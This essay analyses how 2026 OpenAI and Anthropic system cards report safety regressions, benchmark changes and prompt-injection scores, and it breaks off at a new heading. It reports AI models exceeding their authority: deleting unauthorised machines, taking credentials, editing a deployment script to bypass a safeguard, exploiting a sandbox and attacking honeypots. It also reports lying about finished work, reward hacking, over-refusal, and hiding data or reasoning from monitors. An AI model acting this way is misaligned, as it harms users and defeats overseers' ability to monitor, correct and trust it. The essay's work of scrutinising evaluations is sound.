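One regression disappeared from the cards. OpenAI's "Connectors" test measures a model's resistance to prompt injection through connectors, which link the model to outside services. The model passes if it ignores instructions planted in what a service returns.

| Share of attacks resisted | GPT-5.5 card, April | GPT-5.6 cards, June and July |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
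| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 1.000 |

*GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, calls the fall from 99.8% to 96.3% a regression. The April card supports this, since GPT-5.4 failed on 0.2% of attacks and GPT-5.5 on 3.7%, about 18 times as many. Thezvi also thought 99.8% was far too high for a realistic test, so he took the fall as a hint about the model's real resistance rather than a measure of it. OpenAI published the scores without comment.

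Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reported a perfect score for GPT-5.5 and unchanged scores for the three older models. The July card repeated these figures. Neither card's prompt injection section explains the change, and the only guidance is the general note that comparison values come from recent snapshots.

The new GPT-5.5 snapshot may have been better at resisting these attacks, or OpenAI may have changed the attacks or the grader. The Instant models' scores suggest the second explanation. Between May and August, GPT-5.3 Instant rose from 0.990 to 0.998 and GPT-5.5 Instant from 0.992 to 1.000. These gains are small in absolute terms, but GPT-5.3 Instant's failure rate fell by four-fifths and GPT-5.5 Instant's fell to zero. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained both of these superseded models, so an easier test or a more lenient grader seems the better explanation.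 In that case, the April regression may have been partly a grading error, and GPT-5.4's score should have changed too.

If the April figure was wrong, OpenAI was right to replace it, but it should have disclosed the change, as it did for the hate score in the same card. A reader who starts with the July card sees GPT-5.5 improving slightly on GPT-5.4 and has no reason to suspect that OpenAI had earlier measured a decline.

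### Retired tests

In September, OpenAI dropped the Connectors test because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. It gave the same reason for dropping a harder test of prompt injection through search and function calls, although GPT-5.6 Sol had still failed that test 9% of the time in July. The replacement is a set of attacks by GPT-Red, an AI model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models.

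A saturated test can't measure further progress, but it can still catch a decline. If the next model had fallen from 100% to 96% on Connectors, OpenAI would have had a warning, and the April card contained a fall of that size. Keeping an old test also puts little burden on readers. OpenAI still reports the original HealthBench, for example, although it believes the test is nearing the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise.

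Other tests were dropped because they were faulty. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says it stopped using two monitorability tests, one on scheming and one on memory, until it could fix their grading. Before GPT-5.4, it had also replaced its main jailbreak test with a harder one in which attackers adapt over several turns. These are good reasons, but each change ends one series of figures and starts another.

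### How small steps add up

Even if every figure in a table is sound, comparing each model only with the one before can hide a long decline. If a failure rate rises by 10% with every release, each step may pass as noise, yet the rate will roughly double after seven releases. These are the failure rates for four successive models in the GPT-5.6 card:

| Failure rate | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
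|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 2.5% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Gore | 12.3% | 16.9% | 20.0% | 29.2% |
| Self-harm, simulated user | 4.5% | 2.3% | 13.2% | 14.4% |

OpenAI says that the GPT-5.6 models perform similarly to previous thinking models on its list of hard prompts, except on gore. For violent illicit behaviour, this is fair compared with GPT-5.5, as the failure rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. But the rate is 2.6 times GPT-5.2's. A separate table, which OpenAI does not comment on, shows that Sol's failure rate on self-harm with a simulated user is six times GPT-5.4's.

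The gore results show how a trend can emerge from steps that are each too small to notice. The four models failed 8, 11, 13 and 19 requests from a list of probably 65. Chance could easily explain any one of the three increases, but it would produce a gap as large as the one between 8 and 19 only about one time in thirty.

However, the mixed measurement dates weaken the evidence for all three trends. For violent illicit behaviour, the biggest jump is between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and it depends entirely on GPT-5.5's July score. In April, GPT-5.5 had failed less often than either older model.

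One way to deal with this is to compare models only within the same card and then multiply the ratios, much as statisticians do with price indices when the basket of goods changes. On violent illicit behaviour, GPT-5.5 failed 0.84 times as often as GPT-5.2 in the April card (2.1 ÷ 2.5), and Sol failed 1.10 times as often as GPT-5.5 in the July card (6.6 ÷ 6.0). The product is 0.92, so the apparent increase from 2.5 to 6.6 disappears. On simulated self-harm, the same method gives Sol about 3.0 times the failure rate of GPT-5.4 (6.3 ÷ 2.3 × 14.4 ÷ 13.2), while comparing the two across cards gives about 6 times (14.4 ÷ 2.3).

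The multiplied ratios are a better guide than the direct comparison if the test changed and GPT-5.5 did not, and a worse one if the reverse is true. The re-scored results for the Instant models suggest that both tests became stricter, which favours the lower figures. Performance on violent illicit behaviour may not have declined over the long term. Performance on simulated self-harm got worse by either calculation, and a threefold rise in failures is hard to reconcile with steady performance.

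### Tests built from the old model's failures

A new model can look better than an older one on a test built from the older model's failures, even when both have the same weaknesses. Suppose a developer has 1,000 requests, and any model fails each of the 900 easy ones 1% of the time and each of the 100 hard ones half the time. The old model answers each request once and fails about 59 of them (9 easy and 50 hard). The developer keeps those 59 as a test.

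The old model failed all of these requests, because they were chosen on that basis. A new model of the same quality would fail about 25 of the hard requests and almost none of the easy ones, for a failure rate of about 43%. The developer could then report that the failure rate had more than halved, even though the new model was no better than the old one.

Running the old model again removes this bias, since it would also fail about 25 on a second attempt. But a re-run doesn't help if the old model fails certain requests every time and the new model tends to fail different ones.

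OpenAI acknowledges this kind of bias in the Astra card's jailbreak set. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. This guards against Astra having only learned one attacker's habits, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers is fairer because the attackers adjust to whichever model they are attacking. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too, so its improvement is probably real, though the fixed jailbreak set may exaggerate it.

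The bias matters most when the reported gain is small. OpenAI measures factual errors on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. GPT-5.5's replies contained an error 3% less often than GPT-5.4's. thezvi points out that this test should give any new model a small edge, and he doubts that the result reflects a general improvement. The choice of conversations could explain the entire 3% gain.

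### Changes after publication

A card can also change after a reader has taken figures from it. When OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September, it recorded the change in a log but did not list the old values, so someone who had copied them would have to compare the whole table to see which scores had changed.

On the same day, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests. It left the original results in the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A reader of a later card will therefore need to know which of the two sets OpenAI is using as the baseline.

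In an earlier revision, on 9 September, OpenAI removed a plot comparing metrics from the section on metagaming, which is a model's reasoning about how people will grade or monitor it. OpenAI said the plot had caused confusion. The same section uses the term "oversight gaming" for what the GPT-5.6 card called "undermining evaluation validity", so anyone tracing that measure has to search for both names.

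OpenAI also added the GPT-Red attacks to the web version of the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, almost four weeks after publication, so copies saved in July lack them. Corrections and additions make a card more accurate, and OpenAI dates its changes. That will be enough for many readers, but those comparing figures over time also need the superseded ones.

### What a comparable series would need

To make figures comparable across cards, a developer would have to keep the test cases and grader fixed. If it changed either, it would have to rerun older models, print the old and new values side by side, and explain the difference. OpenAI has done some of this. When it changed its version of HealthBench in April, it recomputed scores for models back to GPT-5 and warned readers that the new scores might not match earlier cards. It also tested Astra on both the old and updated versions of its alignment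 tests, which helps readers connect old results with new ones.

Fixed tests become less informative as models approach the maximum score or learn the questions in training. A developer can add harder tests while still running the old ones, and can keep some test cases private. It can also compare each new model with both its predecessor and one fixed older model, to measure slow declines across several releases.

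Saving the launch snapshot would help most in comparing figures from successive cards. If OpenAI had run the April snapshot of GPT-5.5 on the July version of each test, comparing the result with the April score would show how much the test had changed, and comparing it with the July score would show how much the model had changed. For Connectors, that run would probably have shown whether GPT-5.5's perfect score came from the new snapshot or the new test.

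## What OpenAI's cards report from GPT-5 to GPT-6

Figures from different OpenAI cards cannot be reliably compared, but each card compares its model with a predecessor under the same conditions. In simulated coding work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol more than GPT-5.5. It reported large improvements for GPT-6 Astra, but also found that monitors were less able to detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning.

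### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

The first regression of the period, calculator hacking, was discovered only after OpenAI had released GPT-5.1. In calculator hacking, a model does arithmetic in the browser and passes it off as a web search. OpenAI classes this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training in a way its developers did not intend.

This behaviour was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In GPT-5.1 it was more frequent than any other misaligned behaviour OpenAI tracked in those models. That implies a rate above 207 per 100,000 replies, the rate at which GPT-5.4 made false claims about tool results. Williams and colleagues found that the behaviour had largely disappeared in GPT-5.2 but partly returned in GPT-5.4.

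In July 2026, OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in its chat simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a good sign, although an earlier version of the simulation had badly underestimated the behaviour in GPT-5.4.

### GPT-5.5 oversteps more often

For the GPT-5.5 card in April, OpenAI replayed internal coding sessions with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It concluded that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" across several categories, nearly always at low severity. Two months later, in its post on deployment simulation, OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as more misaligned in *most* categories, which is a stronger claim about what appears to be the same comparison.

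OpenAI sorted the flagged sessions into recurring patterns, which human reviewers checked. The patterns that became significantly more common with GPT-5.5 included treating existing work as its own, ignoring users' limits on what code it could change, and taking action when the user was only asking a question. OpenAI did not explain the increase. thezvi suggests that a greater readiness to act could explain it, but writes that the change "still seems to count as backsliding". That seems right, since editing code when the user only asked a question causes a problem for them whatever the reason.

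OpenAI found no increase in serious misbehaviour, reporting a severity-3 rate of 0.01% for both models. But any rate between 0.005% and 0.015% rounds to 0.01%, so one model's unrounded rate could be almost three times the other's.

The severity grades also depend on the monitor. OpenAI tested it on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled severity 3, running each ten times, and the monitor graded them at severity 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts it did so 69% of the time. OpenAI then removed the description of each known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to simulate a kind nobody had seen before. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity-3 cases at least a 2, but gave fewer than half of them a 3. Human reviewers at OpenAI mainly read transcripts graded 3 or 4, so they could have missed a new and serious kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI said it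 was developing extra monitoring stages to find unusual cases at the lower grades.

Some behaviour improved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. When told to undo its own changes after a long session, GPT-5.5 did so perfectly 52% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4. It was also slightly better at leaving users' work intact. Results on ordinary ChatGPT conversations were mixed. The rate of invented facts appeared to rise, but OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms.

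Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*.

OpenAI mentioned none of these regressions in the introduction to the GPT-5.5 card. It wrote there that the model "asks for less guidance" and keeps going until a task is done.

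### GPT-5.6 Sol and persistence

Three months later, OpenAI said persistence had probably caused a more serious regression. In another replay of internal coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI described the absolute rate as low (it was 0.135% in the September simulation).

OpenAI also saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use of Sol inside the company. The two methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

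OpenAI published three examples from internal traffic, as summarised by its monitor:

- A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone.
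- Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. When challenged, it found that the script had simply been given the expected answer.
- A job could not read its cloud files. Sol searched hidden stores of credentials, copied access tokens to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised this.

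OpenAI suspects that the rise came partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which OpenAI's staff use heavily. It had seen stronger effects when a model's standing instructions emphasised persistence, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The explanation would fit two of the examples well, in which Sol met an obstacle and worked around it. It fits the false claim in the research draft less well, unless Sol was persisting in finishing the draft rather than in making it correct.

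A change in training may have contributed. OpenAI dropped its extra instructions to be careful with users' files while also aiming for more autonomy. Sol overwrote users' work somewhat more often than GPT-5.5, but the two models tied at 0.44 on a stricter measure that also required completing the task correctly.

In ordinary chat, the simulation predicted that Sol would make about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and give 10% fewer replies that concealed uncertainty. An automated audit of the simulated replies found no new kinds of misbehaviour. Sol might therefore seem better to users who only chat with it but worse to those who leave it to work on code. OpenAI advised these coding users to supervise it, particularly over long sessions.

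### GPT-6 Astra and obstacles

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote several tests of what a model does when something prevents it from finishing a task, the behaviour that had worsened in Sol. It ran them without the released product's safeguards, and the figures here are for maximum reasoning effort.

In the warnings test, the model is working in a simulated office and has just met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error or a notice that a policy forbids the action. The model should respect the barrier, but GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI thinks its usual safeguards would have stopped many of the attempts.

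A second test gives the model a chance to cheat. It uses ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into an assigned target and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and hid a second flag outside the assigned target, in the test infrastructure. It built two of these planted targets, known as honeypots. One was an internal registry of software packages with a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator.

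The idea for the honeypot came from the Hugging Face incident earlier in 2026, in which OpenAI agents were working on difficult ExploitGym problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately only 1.3% of the time, so it almost always failed the task without taking the shortcut.

Sol also considered finding accomplices more often than Astra did. In a sample of Sol's honeypot runs, 43% of the chains of thought contained speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4% for Astra. Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases.

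OpenAI acknowledges that neither result shows that Astra will stay within its authority elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises.

### Astra at work

OpenAI also tested Astra in simulated email, messaging, sales and project-management software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and ask the user. Users get this policy by default.

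| Share of runs with a misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

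Astra's overall rate was 82% lower than Sol's without the policy and 63% lower with it. The second figure is the better guide to what users would notice. The policy more than halved Sol's rate but made little difference to Astra's, perhaps because Astra had already learned most of the caution the policy requires. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

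Astra was also less deceptive than Sol in tests designed to provoke dishonesty. On coding tasks, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often. In another test, OpenAI gave the models tasks that needed a web search, but with a broken search tool, and counted how often they failed to admit this in their final message. OpenAI first reported that Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra. In an appendix dated 29 September, it gave rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of almost 49. OpenAI had updated the test in between, which probably explains the difference. The percentages are more useful than the ratio, because when the better model rarely fails, a change of a few percentage points in its rate can change the ratio greatly.

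### Which tests were new to Astra

A model can do well on a test because its training covered similar situations. OpenAI says it built two of these tests, the warnings test and the Auto-review test, after Astra had finished training. In the Auto-review test, Astra never tried to get round a blocked command. The results of these two tests are OpenAI's clearest evidence that Astra's restraint carries over to unfamiliar situations.

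The honeypot result is slightly weaker evidence of this. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target the test or reproduce the incident, but its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and it regards the honeypot as a test of whether that training transfers. The workplace tests are more directly linked to training, because OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the confirmation policy. Those results show that the training worked in the kind of setting it was meant for.

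### What got worse in Astra

Astra drew fewer serious flags than Sol in the coding simulation, but flags for searching for credentials rose. OpenAI does not explain the rise or give the number of these flags in the text. One of its examples of Astra's serious misbehaviour involved such a search. When a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another example, a safeguard stopped Astra from deploying unreviewed code, so Astra changed the deployment script to allow an exception. Both resemble Sol's behaviour in July, when it moved cached credentials to keep a job running.

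The larger decline was in monitorability. OpenAI measures this by asking a second model what Astra did, then scoring how often that monitor catches the behaviour in question and how often it correctly finds none. The monitor did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning when given only the chain of thought, and generally did worse when given everything.

Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter, sometimes empty or nearly empty, and often lacked the evidence a monitor needs. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol was more open about bypassing the rule. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate.

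A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but part of that gain is misleading. When OpenAI told both models to smuggle out confidential figures in one test, Sol hid them in acrostics and image data, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments. Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding the figures, and OpenAI did not find that it had less intent to hide them.

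Astra also has far more control over its own chain of thought. OpenAI tests this by asking a model to reason under an odd constraint, such as alternating capital and small letters or thinking about something other than the question. A model that can do this might also be able to hide incriminating reasoning. On chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI had already reported a rise in July, from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 1.3% for Sol on much longer chains of thought, and said it was investigating the cause.

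By September, OpenAI still had no explanation. It had found that Astra's control and its ability to solve problems without written reasoning increased together during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not caused the change by directly rewarding or penalising what Astra wrote in its chain of thought.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model was less likely to misbehave. That argument is weakest for the coding simulation, where the monitor relied on the chain of thought, and stronger for the honeypot result. In further tests where Astra and GPT-6 Sol exploited the honeypot, a monitor with full access caught them every time, probably because their actions revealed the exploit.

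OpenAI promised not to accept further declines in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit was.

### GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and dots

On 22 September, OpenAI added results for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, using slightly updated versions of five alignment tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did a little worse on the new versions. It retried or evaded a blocked command in 7.3% of runs, up from 5%, and attacked the honeypot in 59.6%. None of the three GPT-6 models attacked the honeypot. GPT-6 Sol never tried to get round a blocked command, while Luna tried but never succeeded. On warnings, Luna improved much more than GPT-6 Sol, whose reduction in failures OpenAI calls modest.

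In the message-board test, GPT-6 Sol took the specified unauthorised action in 11% of the runs where it found the board, a higher rate than Astra's but much lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Luna never took the action, but it found the board in only 76% of runs, while the other models found it in at least 96%.

In the coding simulation, GPT-6 Sol received fewer serious flags than its predecessor, but flags for exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) increased. OpenAI gave no reason. GPT-6 Sol also scored higher on a measure of control over the chain of thought, at 23.2% compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

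Both cheaper models got worse at handling risky cybersecurity requests in chat. GPT-6 Sol gave safe responses 95.7% of the time, down from 98.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Luna's score fell from 98.6% to 95.1%. Sol therefore failed about 2.5 times as often as its predecessor and Luna 3.5 times as often, though OpenAI calls these regressions modest. The scores measure the models without OpenAI's other safeguards.

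A week later, OpenAI reported on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and can do many tasks in a row. What the agent was authorised to do often changed between tasks, and it had to work this out from context. The monitor flagged moderate overstepping in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe. The model was the same in both cases, so a user could see behaviour get worse just by giving it more tasks in a row.

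### Where the regressions appear

OpenAI's opening summaries became more informative during 2026. The introduction to the GPT-5.5 card has no list of safety findings. OpenAI began opening its cards with such a list in June, with the GPT-5.6 preview card. It listed Sol's tendency to exceed the user's intent, but disclosed only in the body of the July card that Sol had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. In Astra's summary, OpenAI reported the decline in monitorability but left out the rise in credential searching.

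| Model | Behaviours that worsened | Behaviours that improved | Worsening in the opening summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Calculator hacking | | Discovered after release |
| GPT-5.4 | Calculator hacking; false claims about tool results | Less control over its chain of thought | Measured after release |
| GPT-5.5 | Exceeding instructions in coding work, mostly at low severity | Undoing its own changes; preserving users' work | No |
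| GPT-5.6 Sol | Severity-3 actions; overwriting users' work; control over its chain of thought | False claims of finished work and concealed uncertainty in chat | Partly: exceeding the user's intent, within an item on cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Astra | Credential searching; monitorability; control over its chain of thought | Respecting warnings and blocked commands; honeypot attacks; workplace errors; deception | Monitorability and control, yes; credential searching, no |
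| GPT-6 Sol | Exfiltration flags; risky cybersecurity requests in chat; control over its chain of thought | Respecting blocked commands; honeypot attacks; deception | No |
| GPT-6 Luna | Risky cybersecurity requests in chat | Respecting warnings; honeypot attacks; deception | No |

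## What Anthropic's cards report from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5.5

In its 2026 cards, Anthropic usually reported that its newest model behaved about as well as its predecessor overall, or better, but that some behaviours had got worse. Its overall measure is the "misaligned behavior" score from its automated behavioural audit, an average over thousands of simulated conversations. In August 2026, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

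The early reports contain few warnings. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, including Claude Opus 4. They judged that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that a model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In November, Anthropic described Opus 4.5 as "broadly well-aligned", with low rates of undesirable behaviour.

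Three months later, Anthropic found a weakness that its earlier tests of Opus 4.5 had missed. In new tests, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 operated ordinary programs on a graphical desktop, and both were easier to misuse there than in text conversations. In one case, Opus 4.6 filled a spreadsheet with instructions for making mustard gas. Opus 4.5 gave similar results in these tests, so Anthropic concluded that the problem was not new. It suspects that its standard alignment training works less well in graphical settings.

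### Claude Opus 4.6

For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic ran about 770 seed instructions three times on each model it compared. It described Opus 4.6's overall rate of misaligned behaviour as "comparable" to that of Opus 4.5, its best previous model, though it published the scores only as charts. In the abstract, Anthropic also reported "some increases in misaligned behaviors in specific areas" and gave two examples: concealing sabotage, and overstepping instructions when using a computer. The alignment chapter describes these and several others:

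- Anthropic gave the models impossible tasks on a graphical desktop. Opus 4.6 used unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged this. When asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes made one up and sent it.
- When told to complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work, Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at escaping notice. This is a gain in capability, and doesn't show that the model would do such a thing unprompted.
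- In a simulated vending-machine business, Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and avoided paying a refund it had promised. Andon Labs, which ran the test, found such behaviour more often than in earlier models. The instructions had told the model to do what it takes to maximise profits.
- In scenarios where an organisation was hiding serious harm, Opus 4.6 was slightly more inclined to act against it, typically by leaking documents to regulators or the press.

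Anthropic's staff saw similar overstepping in their own work. Opus 4.6 once needed to log in to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and used an access token it knew belonged to someone else instead of asking the user to log in. In another case, it thought a program it had started was broken and shut down everything the user was running on the system.

The card is inconsistent about how serious these findings are, and its introduction is milder than its alignment chapter. In the introduction, Anthropic says that none of the issues "rise to concerning levels", but in the alignment chapter it writes "We find this concerning" about the model's skill at concealment and uses "Concerningly" about its overstepping on graphical desktops.

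Opus 4.6 mostly improved in coding. In more than 100 realistic coding scenarios, Anthropic found it more careful than Opus 4.5 with commands that could destroy work and more likely to check files before acting. It was also less likely to refuse to help with AI safety research. Users may therefore find it more careful than its predecessor in coding but less careful when it operates a desktop. Extra instructions reduced the overstepping in coding but not on graphical desktops.

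Anthropic compared how often Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 misrepresented how much of the work they had done, and its two methods gave opposite results. In real conversations that users had rated or Anthropic's filters had flagged, Opus 4.6 did this more often. When both models wrote new replies in conversations where Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 had misbehaved, Opus 4.6 did it less often. The first method covers the models' own conversations, including new kinds of failure, while the second shows whether they repeat the failures of older models. The first is more useful for finding regressions, but Anthropic had not fully validated the grading in either.

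### How an average hides a worsening behaviour

Anthropic's tests of cheating show how an average can stay flat while one of its components gets worse. Anthropic gave models impossible coding problems and counted how often they cheated instead of giving up. It ran the test once with minimal instructions and once with an explicit request not to cheat. The last column is the simple average of the two rates.

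| Share of impossible tasks on which the model cheated | Minimal instructions | Told not to cheat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% | 36.5% |

Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 in both versions of the test. Its average matches Sonnet 4.5's, but it cheated more often when told not to (23% against 20%), which a reader who saw only the average would miss. The difference of three percentage points may be noise, but much larger changes can also cancel out in an average.

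The audit's overall score is also an average, and covers far more situations. Suppose a grader scores each conversation out of ten, and the score doubles from 2 to 4 on 20 of the 770 seeds. The overall average rises by 0.05 points (2 × 20 ÷ 770), and an average improvement of about 0.05 points on the other 750 seeds would cancel it out. Even without that improvement, the rise could be smaller than the margin of error, which would be about 0.06 points for an average over 2,400 conversations if individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

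An average score also combines how often a model misbehaves with how badly. Anthropic gives the example of one model that provides detailed guidance on chemical weapons 25% of the time when asked, and another that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. If a harmless reply scored 0, the birthday sabotage 2 and the weapons guidance 8, both models would average 2. Anthropic therefore includes charts in an appendix that separate severity from frequency, and its staff read some of the worst transcripts. The staff found rare cases in which Opus 4.6 gave significant help with explosives or illegal drugs when the request used scientific language.

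An average score can also miss a regression in tests it excludes. Anthropic measured Opus 4.6's overstepping on graphical desktops in a separate test and excluded its trial audits of graphical computer use from the overall score, so that score could stay level however much the model overstepped in those tests.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5

*Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling the model the best-aligned it had released "by a significant margin". Anthropic also said that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. Both statements can be true, because if a model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises by 50%.

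In a separate risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also said it would have to speed up its work on reducing risks to keep them low.

Two less capable models followed. allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Opus 4.7 improved at following instructions but got worse at retrieving several pieces of information from a long text, which is a loss of capability. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. That conclusion covered weapons and automated AI research as well as misalignment, so it doesn't show that the rating for misalignment alone had already gone up.

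In June, Anthropic reported in the card's executive summary that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed in how they responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, but it gave no figures there. It also said there was room for improvement in some areas of child safety. According to Anthropic, changes to the system prompt on claude.ai (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) largely dealt with these problems, and it was working to fix them in training for later models. Companies that build their own services on Claude write their own system prompts, so a change on claude.ai does not protect the users of those services.

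Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "broadly comparable" to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview at resisting malicious attacks, including prompt injection, when working as an agent. In coding and computer use, it scored worse than one of them and better than the other.

### Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1

Sonnet 5, released at the end of June, improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most of Anthropic's alignment measures but did not match the recent Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic disclosed a few minor regressions. Sonnet 5 was more likely to follow harmful system prompts and more susceptible to prefill attacks, in which someone writes the start of the model's reply to get it to continue in the same way. It was also slightly more often a "wet blanket", Anthropic's term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It flattered users less and invented fewer facts, but it also speculated much more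 often that it was being tested, which makes its improvements harder to interpret.

In July, Anthropic reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. In September's comparison with Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, Opus 5 scored best on overall misaligned behaviour.

Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to believe users who said without proof that they were authorized. It was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompt instructions to state falsehoods it considered mostly harmless. But it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task. Anthropic disclosed all of this in the executive summary.

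In rare cases during real use inside the company, Anthropic also saw Mythos 5.1 work around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic says that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. During outside testing, the model also exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated this incident low in severity.

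### Opus 5.5

Anthropic says Opus 5.5 has the best audit results of any model it has tested. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in an audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), says the model is much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given.

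Most of the regressions are in tests of how the model handles harmful requests. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5, but it did worse on requests for help with surveillance and influence operations. On single requests, it gave slightly fewer harmless responses, with the decline mainly in responses about illegal drugs.

As an agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so Anthropic may have removed some necessary refusals along with unnecessary ones. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards in its products, which could stop some of the harmful replies.

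The introduction to Anthropic's launch post says that Opus 5.5 is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The card says that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt injection test, but that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions, an exception the post doesn't mention.

The good result comes from Anthropic's own audit. The launch post names METR, a research organisation, as one of the outside evaluators that tested Opus 5.5 before release, but METR (2026) says its summary does not attempt to assess the model's alignment. It focused on whether the model could greatly speed up AI research.

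### From "very low" to "low"

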